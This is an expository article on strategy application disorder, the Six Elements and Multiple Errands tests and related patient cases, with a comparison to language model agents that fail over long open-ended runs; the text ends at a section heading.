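# Strategy application disorder: frontal patients who pass short tests and fail long, open-ended tasks, and the comparison with language model agents

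## Frontal damage, tests of executive function and language model agents

Strategy application disorder is a disturbance of everyday behaviour that usually follows damage to the frontal lobes of the brain. People with the disorder score normally on standard psychological tests but become disorganised when they have to manage several simple jobs by themselves. A man with the disorder might have a normal IQ and sort cards correctly for a quarter of an hour in the clinic. He might then go to the shops with a list of errands and come back with half of them undone, even though he understands each one and could do it on request.

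Shallice and Burgess (1991), in *Deficits in strategy application following frontal lobe damage in man*, described three patients of this kind, all with head injuries that involved the prefrontal cortex. They showed the problem with two tests, the Six Elements Test, done at a desk, and the Multiple Errands Test, done in a real shopping area. Both consist of fairly simple tasks that the person has to fit into 15 to 30 minutes without being told when to move from one to the next. All three patients had severe difficulty with both tests and typically spent too long on individual tasks. Yet all three scored well on perception, language and intelligence, and two of them also did well on a variety of other tests of frontal lobe function. This last result is odd because clinicians use those other tests to find the effects of frontal damage, and both patients had obvious trouble from theirs.

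A language model agent is a language model that works through a job in repeated steps. Such agents seem to show a similar contrast, since they can do well on short evaluations and still go wrong over a long piece of work. Whether they have anything else in common with the patients depends on exactly what the patients have lost, and on the evidence for that loss.

### Executive function and the prefrontal cortex

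Executive function is an umbrella term for the mental processes that control other mental processes. Wood and Worthington (2017), in *Neurobehavioral Abnormalities Associated with Executive Dysfunction after Traumatic Brain Injury*, list the main ways it breaks down: trouble planning, organising and prioritising; inflexible attention; difficulty forming concepts; poor working memory (holding information in mind and updating it); and an inability to monitor one's own behaviour and adapt it as circumstances change. Psychologists can't observe these problems directly and must infer them from how people perform on tasks, so their conclusions depend heavily on which tasks they choose.

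The prefrontal cortex is the part of the frontal lobes in front of the areas that control movement. Three of its regions matter for strategy application disorder. The dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, on the upper outer side, supports what Wood and Worthington call "cold" executive functions, which involve logic and reasoning. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part just above the eyes, works with the neighbouring orbitofrontal cortex to support "hot" functions, such as judging the emotional and motivational significance of events. The rostral prefrontal cortex, at the front end of the lobes, corresponds roughly to area 10 on Brodmann's map of the brain's surface. Wood and Worthington describe a hypothesis from Paul Burgess and colleagues that this region works as a gateway, directing attention either inwards, to plans and feelings, or outwards, to the surroundings. If so,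 it would support multitasking and remembering to carry out an intended action after a delay.

These assignments are rough. Any real task draws on many processes at once, and a head injury seldom respects the borders of a region.

### What the standard tests ask and what they leave out

Four short tests come up again and again in the literature on the disorder.

In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, a person matches cards one at a time by colour, shape or number. The examiner does not reveal which rule applies and says only "right" or "wrong" after each card. After a run of correct matches, the examiner changes the rule without announcing it, and the person has to work out from the feedback that it has changed.

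In the Stroop test, a person sees colour words printed in ink of a different colour, such as "red" in blue ink, and has to name the ink colour. Most adults read so automatically that the word interferes with naming the ink colour, and the test measures how well they suppress the urge to read.

In the Trail Making Test, a person draws a pencil line as fast as possible to join circles scattered over a page. Part A uses only numbers. Part B, which is harder, alternates between numbers and letters (1, A, 2, B and so on).

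In the Tower of London test, the person moves coloured beads between three pegs, one at a time, to copy an arrangement the examiner shows. A good score requires few moves, so it helps to work out the sequence before moving any beads.

In their review *Prefrontal cortex and neurological impairments of active thought*, Shallice and Cipolotti link card sorting to switching lines of thought, Stroop to inhibition, and the Tower of Hanoi (a close relative of the Tower of London) to planning. They report that frontal lesions typically impair performance on all three. But card sorting has several components, including discovering the rule, and later research found that poor Trail Making performance is not specific to frontal lesions. A low score can therefore have causes outside the frontal lobes, and a good score is evidence only about the processes that the test requires.

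The examiner provides much of the structure in these sessions. She removes each task before presenting the next and tells the person when to begin. In card sorting she comments on every response, and in Trail Making she points out mistakes so that the person can correct them. The materials also help, because the next card or the target arrangement of beads is in plain view. Each test usually lasts only minutes, and she says when it is over.

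Someone running an afternoon of errands has to decide what to do first, how long to spend on it, when to switch to something else and when everything is done. Buying bread or posting a letter is much easier than solving a hard tower problem, but the person has to keep track of the plan alone. Hansen, De Amicas and colleagues (2018) point out that executive problems show most readily in complex, unpredictable situations outside a person's routine, such as family turning up unexpectedly for dinner, and that standardised assessments often miss them. They note that the Multiple Errands Test grew out of this observation about people with frontal damage.

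Open-ended tasks differ from standard executive tests in more than who decides when to switch. *Multitasking, working memory and remembering intentions* (Logie, Law and colleagues, 2010) contrasts everyday multitasking with laboratory experiments in which people alternate rapidly between two trivial jobs, such as classifying numbers as odd or even and letters as vowels or consonants. In some of these experiments, participants choose when to switch. Healthy people then tend to stick with one job, and when they do switch, they respond more slowly by tens of milliseconds. The jobs have no natural end point, whereas most errands do. Errands also take far longer and differ more from one another. An open-ended task therefore differs from a standard test in several ways at once, including duration, number of goals, absence of prompts and freedom of order. If a patient fails the task but passes the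 test, we cannot tell from that alone which of these differences caused the failure.

### Delayed intentions

One candidate is prospective memory, which is remembering to carry out a delayed intention at the right time or on the right occasion. A delayed intention is something a person has decided to do later, after other activity has intervened, such as buying stamps on the way home or taking the eggs off the heat in four minutes. Psychologists distinguish prospective memory from retrospective memory, which is memory for past events and for information already learned. Prospective memory can fail while retrospective memory still works. For example, someone who forgets to stop at the post office may be able to recite the whole shopping list, including the stamps, a minute later.

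Fergus Craik and Ellen Bialystok devised a computer task that shows what prospective memory demands. The participant makes a simulated breakfast of five foods with different cooking times, starting and stopping each at the correct moment, while laying places at a table on another screen. Laying the table gives no cue that a food needs attention. When Logie and colleagues gave this task to 50 people aged 18 to 25 and 50 aged 45 to 60, the middle-aged group did significantly worse, with longer delays in starting the foods. Logie and Elizabeth Maylor ran a far larger internet study with the BBC, with 318,614 participants aged 8 to 80, which included one test of prospective memory and one of retrospective memory. Both declined across middle age, prospective memory much more steeply. A single test is a poor measure of any one person, but with that many participants the difference between the two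 declines is unlikely to be noise.

Errands and the Six Elements Test involve many delayed intentions, since every task not yet begun is one, while the standard tests involve almost none. According to Logie and colleagues, Shallice and Burgess concluded that their patients had trouble keeping track of their intentions to switch tasks, acting on them, or both.

### Why a dissociation counts as evidence

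The case for saying that the patients have lost something specific rests on dissociation, in which a person keeps one ability and loses another. If damage can remove the second and leave the first, the two cannot depend on exactly the same machinery. Shallice and Cipolotti describe the assumption behind this as subtraction: to a first approximation, a lesion takes components out of a system and the rest carries on. (They add that recovery after the injury complicates matters.)

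The contrast was sharp in a patient known as ANG, who had damage low on the outer side of the left frontal lobe. When she saw a picture of a simple scene, such as a girl skating, she described it correctly 34 times out of 34. When she saw a picture of a single object, such as a telephone, and had to make up a sentence that included it, she failed all six times. Her grammar and vocabulary were evidently in working order, but a telephone allows any number of sentences, whereas a girl skating suggests more or less one. ANG's condition, dynamic aphasia, is a speech disorder distinct from strategy application disorder, but her results show a similar pattern of doing well when the situation narrows the choices and badly when it leaves them open.

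A single contrast of this kind may only mean that the failed task is harder, so that a mild, general loss shows up there first. To rule that out, researchers look for a double dissociation, in which some patients fail the first task and pass the second while others do the reverse. A difference in difficulty alone can't explain both patterns. Burgess (2000), in *Strategy application disorder*, reported striking dissociations between multitasking tests and two of the most common executive tests, card sorting and verbal fluency (producing as many words as possible that fit a rule, such as a first letter). He took them to show the minimum extent to which executive function divides into separate parts.

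The patients' normal IQ bears on the same dispute. John Duncan and colleagues have argued that one set of frontal and parietal regions, active in many kinds of difficult task, underlies fluid intelligence, the ability to reason through unfamiliar problems. If executive failure were only a loss of fluid intelligence, nobody with intact fluid intelligence would show it. Shallice and Cipolotti judge that this account holds only for some tests. Roca and colleagues found in 2010 that reduced fluid intelligence was enough to explain frontal patients' poor card sorting, but did not fully explain their trouble with part B of the Hayling test, where a person has to finish a sentence with a word that makes no sense in it. If that is right, passing both an IQ test and card sorting is weaker evidence that a patient is unimpaired than passing two independent tests would be, because both depend on much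 the same ability.

Normal scores also call for caution. Shallice and Cipolotti point out that healthy people vary widely on tests such as the Stroop, which makes an impairment hard to see in one individual. A patient can fall far below his earlier level and still score within the normal range. Comparing groups will reveal losses that are hidden in a single case.

The opposite mistake is also possible, because two sets of scores can be unrelated even when one ability depends on the other, so long as everyone in the sample has enough of the ability that is needed. The breakfast task is an example. A standard measure of working memory did not correlate with breakfast-making in either age group, though repeating digits backwards modestly predicted it among the young. But when Logie and colleagues had young participants repeat strings of eight digits aloud during the task, their breakfast-making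 suffered very seriously. The task needed some working memory, but less than these people had.

### Language model agents and the question about them

A language model is a program that takes in text and continues it. Developers turn one into an agent by connecting it to tools (a web browser, a file system, a program that executes code) and running it in a loop. At each step, the surrounding software gives the model its instructions and a record of earlier steps. The model's output specifies an action, and the software performs it and adds the result to the record. A run is the whole sequence of steps, from the initial instructions until the model produces a final answer or the software reaches a limit on steps, time or money.

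The model's internal parameters usually stay the same throughout a run. Only the record and any files or notes that the agent has saved and can reopen carry over from one step to the next. The context window is the maximum amount of text the model can take into account at one step, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). Large windows now hold hundreds of thousands of tokens, and in some models a million or more, but an agent that reads through source code and error logs can still fill one. Many systems then use context compaction, in which the model writes a summary of the record so far and the software replaces the record with it. After that, the model cannot use any detail the summary omits unless it is saved in a file.

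Suppose a user tells an agent at the start of a task to leave one folder untouched and to delete all temporary files at the end. Two hundred steps later, those instructions are two lines in a very long record. If a summary has replaced the record, it may have left them out. Deleting the files is, at least formally, a delayed intention, and there is no examiner to remind the agent of it.

Many familiar evaluations of language models resemble card-sorting tests more than errand tests. The evaluator poses one problem with everything relevant in the prompt, and a program or a person scores the answer. The model starts the next problem with no record of the last one. Developers also run long evaluations, so the difference is a matter of degree, but the short ones give the model most of the support that patients get in the clinic: one task at a time, with a clear start and stop.

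The question is whether agents that do well on short evaluations and go wrong over long runs show the same pattern as the patients, and how much researchers can learn about them from the clinical case. A lower success rate on longer jobs would not be enough to answer this, because longer jobs have more steps where something can go wrong, and even a system with no particular weakness in organising its work will fail them more often. An agent would match the disorder more closely if it could do every part of a job when a user asked for that part alone, and still had the rules in its context window, but spent too long on one part, never started another or broke a rule once it had to arrange the parts for itself.

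## How the Six Elements and Multiple Errands tests work

Shallice and Burgess designed both tests to capture the demands of everyday life. Burgess, Alderman and colleagues (2006) write in *The case for the development and use of “ecologically valid” measures* that many traditional executive tests, such as card sorting and the Stroop, are adaptations of procedures that emerged almost by chance, from theories far removed from current ones. They propose that psychologists instead start with something people have to do in everyday life and build a task that represents it. They give the Six Elements and Multiple Errands tests as their example of this approach.

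### The original Six Elements Test

The person has 15 minutes for six tasks, arranged as two sets of three. Each set has one dictation task (speaking an account into a recorder), one task of simple sums and one task of writing down the names of pictured objects. The six tasks contain far more work than anyone could finish in the time.

The examiner explains the tasks and the rules and then leaves the person alone with them. Tranel, Hathaway-Nepple and Anderson modelled their procedure closely on the original in *Impaired behavior on real-world tasks following damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex* (2007), and their examiner watched from outside the room through a one-way window. Someone who looks up after four minutes of arithmetic gets no feedback and is not handed the next task.

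The person may not go straight from one task to the other task of the same kind. For example, they may not move from the first set of sums to the second without doing some picture naming or another kind of task in between. Within each task, the early items earn more points than the later ones, and Tranel and colleagues told their participants to aim for the highest score. Participants can work out from the points rule that they will score more by doing the beginning of every task and then moving on, which allows about two and a half minutes for each.

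Leaving a task unfinished is the hard part. Each sum leads to another that is no harder, and nothing on the table shows when to stop. The person has to interrupt work that is going well because of a decision they made some minutes earlier.

An examiner can count how many of the six tasks the person attempts, note any breach of the order rule and time each task. The times show whether the person spends too long on one task, which *Deficits in strategy application following frontal lobe damage in man* reported as typical of the original patients. Leaving out one task is weak evidence of impairment, because the 20 healthy people whom Tranel and colleagues tested attempted only 4.9 of the six on average.

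### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the first ten items in each task earn 5 points each and every later item earns 1 point. Anna and Ben both complete four items a minute on every task and never make a mistake. Switching tasks takes no time.

Anna gives each task two and a half minutes. Ben spends the first ten minutes on the sums, then fits in two more tasks before time runs out.

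| Task | Anna's minutes | Anna's points | Ben's minutes | Ben's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums, set 1 | 2.5 | 50 | 10 | 80 |
| Pictures, set 1 | 2.5 | 50 | 2.5 | 50 |
| Dictation, set 1 | 2.5 | 50 | 2.5 | 50 |
| Sums, set 2 | 2.5 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Pictures, set 2 | 2.5 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Dictation, set 2 | 2.5 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 15 | 300 | 15 | 180 |

Ben scored 80 points on the sums, from ten items worth 5 points each and thirty worth 1 point each. He and Anna each got 60 items right in 15 minutes, so they were equally fast and accurate, and he broke no rule. But after the first two and a half minutes of sums, each extra minute he spent on them earned 4 points, when a minute at the start of a new task would have earned 20. He lost 16 points a minute this way for seven and a half minutes, which accounts for the whole 120-point difference between their scores.

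Ben would have scored 300 too if an examiner had sat beside him and changed the task every two and a half minutes. He would also perform normally on separate short tests of arithmetic, naming and dictation.

Ben's problem shows in the total score only because the items fall in value. If every item had earned 5 points, both of them would have scored 300 without any help, and only the number of tasks attempted, six against three, would have revealed the problem.

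### The simplified version

In 1996 Barbara Wilson and colleagues included a simplified Six Elements Test in the Behavioural Assessment of the Dysexecutive Syndrome, a battery of six tests that clinicians now use routinely. This Modified Six Elements Test keeps the three kinds of task and the two parts of each. According to *Assessing Cognitive Estimation and Its Effects on Community Integration*, the person has ten minutes, must do at least some of each of the six parts, and may not switch directly between the two parts of the same task.

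The shorter time leaves an average of one minute and 40 seconds for each part. A bigger change is that the examiner now states the goal outright, so people no longer have to work out from a points scheme that they should spread their time across the parts. If a person understands the instruction and still leaves parts untouched, the reason can't be that they failed to see the best strategy.

Counting the parts attempted is a cruder measure than the points total, though. Someone could touch all six parts in the first two minutes, spend the other eight on sums and get full marks for coverage. Roussel, Martinaud and colleagues (2016), in *The Behavioral and Cognitive Executive Disorders of Stroke*, scored their version by the number of tasks a patient attempted within the rules. They treated the result as a measure of planning, although a low number could also come from forgetting the instructions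 or losing track of the time. Their protocol also shows why evidence from the test can be thin, since it put the six tasks last for patients who were too tired or too short of time to do all seven tests in the battery.

A battery's total score can also hide the problem. *Study on the Behavioural Assessment of the Dysexecutive Syndrome (BADS) performance* explains that Wilson's battery is scored out of 24 and that examiners convert the total to a scale with an average of 100. Each of the six tests contributes up to 4 points, so a person who scored zero on the Modified Six Elements Test could still reach 20. A clinician who suspects strategy application disorder therefore needs to look at the separate score for that test.

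The Six Parts Test, a children's version, lasts five minutes. The child counts pictures, writes down the names of pictures and sorts small objects such as beads, with two tasks of each kind. In *Individual differences in children's innovative problem-solving are not predicted by divergent thinking*, the experimenters told children to do a little of every task and never to do two of the same kind in a row. They also stressed that there would not be enough time to finish. This warning makes it easier to interpret why a child stays on the first task, since the child can't reasonably be hoping to finish it before moving on to the others.

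### Other desk tests of the same kind

The Hotel Task, from Tom Manly and colleagues, replaces the abstract exercises with hotel jobs. According to *Neuropsychology, social cognition and global functioning among bipolar, schizophrenic patients*, the person has 15 minutes to spend some time on each of five jobs, including making up guests' bills, sorting coins and proofreading a brochure. The person also has to press a button at two set times to open and close the garage.

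Examiners score the number of jobs attempted, how far the time spent on each departs from the best allocation, and the two garage operations. If the best allocation is an equal one, each job should get three minutes. Suppose someone sorts coins for 11 minutes and gives the other four jobs one minute each. That person gets a perfect score for jobs attempted, but the time measure shows that they spent too long on the coins. The coins got eight minutes too many and each of the other jobs got two minutes too few, a total deviation of 16 minutes.

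The garage button separates two demands that the Six Elements Test combines. Pressing it is a delayed intention with a fixed time, which a person can check on the clock, whereas deciding to leave the coins has no fixed time. A person could manage one and fail at the other.

Shallice, Burgess and two colleagues designed the Greenwich Test to find out at which stage people go wrong. It has a set of rules to learn and only three tasks, so that it fits into ten minutes. Burgess et al. (2000), in *The cognitive and neuroanatomical correlates of multitasking*, gave it to 60 people with brain lesions and 60 matched controls. Before the tasks, the examiner checks how well people have learned the rules and asks for a plan. The examiner then compares the plan with what they do, and afterwards asks them to describe what they did. Someone who knows the rules, describes a sensible plan and then ignores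 it has a different problem from someone who never learned the rules, but the two might well get the same poor score on the Six Elements Test.

Brian Levine and colleagues adapted the Six Elements Test into a Strategy Application Test in 1998 and later revised it. The revised version uses pencil-and-paper tasks such as tracing figures, copying sentences and numbering objects. Some items take much longer than others for the same reward, so the best strategy is to do the quick ones and skip the slow ones. This differs slightly from dividing time among six tasks, because the person has to keep choosing which items are worth doing when working down the page in order would be easiest.

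### The Multiple Errands Test

All these tests take place at a desk, with the materials in front of the person. For the Multiple Errands Test, Shallice and Burgess sent people out to Lamb's Conduit Street, a shopping street near the National Hospital in London, with a list of things to do.

Participants had to buy items such as a brown loaf, find out pieces of information and write them on a postcard, and be at a certain place at a set time. The version that Tranel and colleagues used at a shopping mall in Iowa had 11 tasks: six purchases, four pieces of information and one check-in. Participants received the tasks and rules at the hospital, in writing and aloud, before travelling to the mall. The healthy participants had to be unfamiliar with the area, because most of the patients came from elsewhere and local knowledge would have given the healthy group an advantage.

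Several rules made these errands harder than ordinary shopping. People had to spend as little money as possible, and they could enter a shop only to buy something. The only aids they could use were a watch and things they had bought on the street.

The rules create problems that are not on the list. The clearest example is the postcard. The examiners did not supply a pen and the rules don't allow one from home, so a person can't write down any information until they buy one. It is best to buy a cheap pen early, in a shop that sells something else on the list. The rule about entering shops causes similar trouble. A person may not enter a greengrocer's just to ask the price of tomatoes, but may ask while buying something there. It therefore helps to read the whole list before starting and work out which errands can be combined.

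Testing in the street adds difficulties that desk tests don't have. The errands are spread out, so doing them in a bad order takes more time and walking. A shop may have a queue or be out of brown bread. The person has to deal with shop assistants who don't know about the test. They also have to keep the appointment at a set time, whatever else they are doing.

### Four types of error

An examiner follows the person and records what happens. Shallice and Burgess sorted mistakes into four types, and Tranel and colleagues used the same definitions.

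An inefficiency occurs when the person could have used a more effective strategy, such as buying soap and plasters on one visit to the chemist instead of two. A rule break occurs when the person violates a stated rule, for example by entering a newsagent's to read a headline and leaving without buying anything. An interpretation failure occurs when the person misunderstands what an errand requires, for example by writing down when the library opens when the list asks for its closing time. A task failure occurs when the person fails to carry out an errand or complete it satisfactorily, for example by never buying the stamps.

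A shopper who did all four of these things would have a total of four errors, because Tranel and colleagues added up errors across the types. They also recorded the number of errands attempted, the number completed, the number completed without any error and the total time. These extra measures are needed because the total counts very different mistakes equally. One person might reach four errors by walking back to the chemist's four times but still finish the shopping, while another might reach four by never starting four of the errands.

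In an interpretation failure, the person misreads an instruction. They may still have organised the outing very well, and they would probably make the same mistake in a quiet room. Task failures and rule breaks are closer to the pattern that defines strategy application disorder, provided that the person understood the errand and the rule. One way to check is to ask afterwards. In *Developing and Validating a Big-Store Multiple Errands Test*, Antoniak, Clores and colleagues (2019) interviewed each participant about their errors after the test. A shopper who can state the rule she broke had not permanently forgotten it.

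Researchers count errors differently, so a total from one version is not comparable with a total from another. Antoniak and colleagues grouped inefficiencies and interpretation failures as partial task failures, scored omitted tasks separately and gave one point for every error, including rule breaks. They left some other inefficiencies, and lapses of manners, as unscored notes for the clinician because earlier attempts to score such behaviour had proved unreliable. Inefficiency is the hardest type of error to define, since almost any route through a shop could have been slightly better. One solution is to set the criteria in advance. *Available Virtual Reality-Based Tools for Executive Functions* describes a simulated town in which inefficiencies include visiting the post office twice for one errand, or wandering for at least 30 seconds without carrying out a task. Repeating a finished errand,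 such as going to the doctor twice, is a separate type of error there.

### Errands in hospitals, large stores and simulations

Caroline Knight, Nick Alderman and Burgess developed a simplified version for hospitals in 2002, because a test that depends on a particular street is of little use in another town. *Neuropsychology, social cognition and global functioning* describes an adaptation with 12 subtasks, which include collecting an envelope from the secretary, buying a bottle of mineral water and using the internal telephone. The building is smaller and more sheltered than a shopping street, but the patient still has to find places, deal with people and cope with minor inconveniences.

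Hospitals also differ, so each new site needs its own list of errands. Antoniak and colleagues tried to avoid this by writing one list for large department stores. It has 12 tasks and nine rules. The participant carries a $10 bill and a clipboard listing the tasks and rules. The examiners stay close by but do not help. If the participant asks a question, they reply either "I'll leave that up to you" or "Do your best."

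Antoniak and colleagues changed several of the errands to suit a department store. They replaced the mailing task with returning an item to customer service, because many department stores have no postal counter and people post far fewer things than they did in 1991. They also replaced the stamp with a toothbrush, and added an errand meant to interrupt the others, picking up a store flyer to hand over at the end. They set the appointment ten minutes after the start, because people in the pilot took longer than that to finish and would still be busy with something else. The clipboard now has a pen attached, which removes one of the original difficulties, noticing that a pen is missing.

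Virtual versions give every participant the same shop. *Virtual multiple errands test (VMET)* describes one in which participants practise in a smaller shop, then move through a supermarket with a joystick and press a button to take products from the shelves. *A Computational Approach for the Assessment of Executive Functions* lists the materials for a similar test: a shopping list, the rules, a map, information about the supermarket, a pen and a wristwatch. Participants still have to manage several goals and keep to the rules, but they don't walk anywhere or talk to strangers.

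*Performance in complex life situations* compared a real shopping centre with a virtual one, which kept the appointment task in an altered form. In the real centre, participants had to meet the examiner at a set time and place. In the virtual one, they had to tell the examiner at a set time how many products they had bought. Both tasks require prospective memory, but only the real meeting also requires participants to leave early enough to reach the right place on time.

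The Edinburgh Virtual Errands Test, developed by Logie and colleagues, sets errands in a simulated four-storey building. In the version used in *The relationship between internet-gaming experience and executive functions measured by virtual environment*, participants have eight minutes to complete eight errands. They may change the order of the list, but they may not enter any room that is not on it. Some errands have fixed times, such as turning on a cinema at five and a half minutes. Others have steps that must be done in order, such as collecting a keycard in one room before unlocking another. The building has no shop assistants or queues, but participants who follow the original order of the list will waste time going up and down the stairs.

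## Case reports of patients who pass standard tests and fail errands

### EVR

Six years before the Six Elements and Multiple Errands tests appeared, Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described EVR, a man whose working life and marriage had collapsed although his test scores were excellent. He was a successful 35-year-old accountant when surgeons removed a large meningioma (a tumour of the membranes that cover the brain) from beneath his frontal lobes. He lost the orbital cortex and the lower inner surface of both lobes. Afterwards he scored above average on the Wechsler scales of intelligence and memory.

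*A study of the performance of patients with frontal lobe lesions* (Goel, Grafman and colleagues, 1997) quotes Eslinger and Damasio's account of what followed. EVR returned to accounting after three months. He soon entered a home-building partnership with a former coworker of questionable reputation whom the company had fired. The business failed and he went bankrupt. He then worked as a warehouse labourer, as a building manager and again as an accountant. Each employer dismissed him, complaining that he was late and disorganised, although his basic skills, manners and temper were fine. His marriage deteriorated, and he moved in with his parents.

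He spent a great deal of time on trivial matters. He needed two hours to get ready for work, and on some days he did nothing but shave and wash his hair. Choosing a restaurant for dinner could take hours because he would drive to each one to see how busy it was. Before buying a small item, he considered the brands, the prices and the best way to pay. He also refused to part with dead houseplants, old phone books and six broken fans.

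Because his measured intelligence was superior, people thought he was faking or exaggerating an illness. But his behaviour stayed the same for eight years. Eslinger and Damasio did not find the same behaviour in comparison patients with damage higher on the inner surface of the frontal lobes or on their outer side.

A life history like this is persuasive mainly because it compares the same person before and after surgery. Plenty of people with healthy brains choose a bad business partner, but EVR had managed a career well until the operation and then could not keep a job in a warehouse. The history is much less useful for working out what had gone wrong. Nobody had given him a fixed set of tasks with rules and a time limit, so there was no way to tell how far below normal he was, or whether he forgot things, misjudged their importance or couldn't stop. Eslinger and Damasio themselves wrote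 of impaired motivation and complex social behaviour, which covers much more than trouble organising errands.

### The three patients of 1991

Shallice and Burgess set out to supply the missing measurements. Goel and colleagues quote them as saying that psychologists needed "quantifiable analogues" of the open-ended situations in which "this subset of frontal patients" would be expected to have problems. The word "subset" shows that Shallice and Burgess were not claiming to describe frontal patients in general.

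The counts in *Deficits in strategy application following frontal lobe damage in man* show that its three head-injured patients did not all have the same pattern of results.

| Tests | Patients who did well |
|---|---|
| Perception, language and intelligence | 3 of 3 |
| Other tests of frontal lobe function | 2 of 3 |
| Six Elements Test | 0 of 3 |
| Multiple Errands Test | 0 of 3 |

All three patients are evidence that a person can be intelligent, speak and perceive normally, and still be severely impaired on open-ended tasks. Given the results in the second row, only two are evidence that such a person can also pass the standard executive tests. A general executive impairment might have caused the third patient's trouble on both the standard tests and the open-ended tasks.

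In 1986, the neurologist Marsel Mesulam noted that some people with frontal damage seem unimpaired in a doctor's office but are plainly handicapped outside it. He wondered whether the office itself provided enough structure to suppress their symptoms. If it did, the three patients should have coped at the desk and failed in the shopping street. They failed in both places, so the lack of open-ended tasks in the standard tests seems to matter more than the room where people take them.

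Shallice and Burgess also concluded that neither poor memory nor poor motivation could explain the failures. Both were plausible explanations, because a patient who has forgotten that there are six tasks, or who doesn't care, will leave some undone.

Shallice and Burgess ruled out a failure of retrospective memory, in which the patients no longer knew the instructions. Prospective memory could still have failed, since a patient could know the plan throughout and not think of it when it was time to switch. Shallice and Burgess favoured an explanation of this kind, in which the patients could not reactivate an earlier intention unless something in front of them signalled it.

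A lack of motivation doesn't easily explain the typical error, staying too long on one task. An unmotivated patient would more likely work slowly, stop early or wander off, but these patients kept working on the wrong thing. This argument isn't conclusive, since a person might be content to keep doing sums and not care about the total score. Good results on intelligence tests are weak evidence against low motivation, because those tests also take effort, but an examiner is there to keep the session moving.

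EVR's mornings look rather similar. He too began with a necessary task he could do, such as shaving, and kept at it long after it stopped being worth the time.

### An architect and a household budget

A shopper can at least tell when each errand is complete, but much professional work has no clear test of completion. Goel and colleagues describe the difference with a scheme from Walter Reitman, who in 1964 divided a problem into a starting state, a goal state and the steps that lead from one to the other. In a well-structured problem, all three are specified. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, the disks begin in a known arrangement, the rules define the legal moves, and there is a definite test for whether the puzzle is solved. "Design a toy airplane" is ill-structured because the designer has to decide whether to use wood or cardboard, how large to make the airplane, whether it should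 fly, and whether to fold it or cut it out.

They add that a tower puzzle may be a poor test of planning in any case. Goel and Grafman had argued in 1995 that people can solve the Tower of Hanoi with strategies that a computer program could follow without searching several moves ahead. Looking ahead is not enough either, because at one point the solver must see that a disk has to go backwards, which seems wrong. If they are right, a patient who does well on such a puzzle and then can't plan an afternoon is less paradoxical than he first appears. (The argument may not carry over entirely to the Tower of London.)

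Goel and Grafman also studied an architect with damage to the right prefrontal cortex. They asked him to redesign their laboratory space and gave the same task to a second architect of similar age and education. The patient understood the task and remarked that it was very simple. In the first phase, problem structuring, an architect works out what the clients need and what the space allows. The patient used his professional knowledge skilfully in this phase, so it was evidently intact.

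He then failed to move from structuring the problem to solving it, as the other architect did. He did not begin preliminary design, the phase in which an architect starts to propose possible layouts, until two thirds of the way through the session. That left a third of the session for producing ideas, choosing between them and working out the details.

The architect spent too long on the first phase and left too little time for the rest. The 1991 patients divided their time in a similar way, but the cause could be different. In the Six Elements Test, a person can leave the sums just by picking up another sheet, because the next task is already provided. The architect had to come up with a design, and perhaps he stayed with the first phase because he had nothing to move on to. The comparison with only one other architect is also weak evidence, since healthy architects presumably differ in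 how long they like to think before drawing.

Goel and colleagues ran a larger study that compared ten men with prefrontal damage, eight of them veterans with penetrating head wounds from the Vietnam War, with ten healthy volunteers. Each participant had to help a fictional young couple with their finances so that they could balance their budget, buy a home within two years, send their children to college in 15 to 20 years and retire in 35. Participants first answered questions about the couple's income and assets, and the experimenter pointed out anything they could not find, so everyone began planning with the same understanding. The experimenter answered questions and offered to do all the arithmetic, but did not start any discussion. Participants thought aloud on video.

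The patients handled individual steps adequately but did poorly on the plan as a whole. They divided their effort badly between the phases of the work. They struggled with having no right answers and no official end point, and they always ended the session before filling in the details and meeting all the goals.

These men stopped too soon, while the 1991 patients went on too long. The two errors may be similar, since in both cases the person has to judge alone whether a piece of work has had enough attention, and misjudges it. Goel and colleagues argue that four known deficits could together explain their results, without a separate deficit of planning. One of the four is poor judgement about whether a plan is adequate and complete.

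Their ten patients are weaker evidence for the dissociation itself. Their average IQ was a normal 101, but they averaged 855 on the Tower of Hanoi against 1,323 for the volunteers, and the five with right-sided damage completed an average of only 3.4 of the six card-sorting categories. Clinicians in an ordinary clinic would have suspected a problem in at least some of these men.

### E.L., who had the damage without the reported problem

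In August 2012 a steel bar more than two and a half metres long fell from the fifth floor of a Brazilian building site and went through the head of a 24-year-old worker kneeling below. It entered near the top of the skull on the right and passed forwards and down to the point between his eyebrows. *E.L., a modern-day Phineas Gage* (de Freitas, Monteiro and colleagues, 2022) describes nine years of follow-up with the worker, E.L. Gage was an American foreman who survived an iron bar through the front of his head in 1848 and whose personality reportedly changed. Scans of E.L. showed extensive damage to the right frontal lobe, including the orbital cortex, the dorsolateral cortex and the frontal pole, where area 10 lies. They showed no damage outside the frontal lobe.

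He left hospital after 15 days. By November he was back at the same construction company with much the same workload. de Freitas and colleagues noticed no decline in his ability to solve daily problems, get on with his coworkers or work efficiently, and they did not learn of any trouble in his family or social life. About nine months after he returned to work, he had a seizure. He then stopped working and started taking an anticonvulsant.

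E.L. had normal results on the Wechsler intelligence scale, the Tower of London and a version of card sorting. He also did as well as healthy people on tests of prospective memory and divided attention, two abilities that multitasking might be expected to need. But he had deficits on parts of the Trail Making Test, on learning a list of words and on the Corsi test, in which a person reproduces a sequence of taps on a set of blocks. His verbal fluency was borderline and his Stroop results were mixed. The drug, or the abnormal slow electrical activity in his brain, may have contributed to some of these weaker results.

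How he managed so well is uncertain, but some evidence suggests that his left hemisphere had taken over part of the work. The researchers briefly disrupted his healthy left dorsolateral cortex with magnetic pulses, then asked him to redraw a complicated figure from memory. His drawings had ranked in the top 10% of everyone tested before the pulses. His performance dropped after them, which did not happen in healthy volunteers. He also showed signs of strain when tapping finger and thumb together, managing about 41 taps a minute with either hand alone but 29 with both.

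E.L. failed some short tests but appeared to organise his life well, the reverse of the two clear cases from 1991. This isn't enough to establish a double dissociation, because the main battery that de Freitas and colleagues report includes neither the Six Elements Test nor the Multiple Errands Test, so it doesn't show how he would have done on either. His job may also have hidden a difficulty, since work on a building site usually comes with fixed hours and a supervisor who decides what needs doing next. EVR had no such help when he drove from restaurant to restaurant. E.L.'s case does show that a person can lose a large part of one frontal lobe, including area 10, without the people around him reporting disorganised behaviour.

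### What a handful of patients can establish

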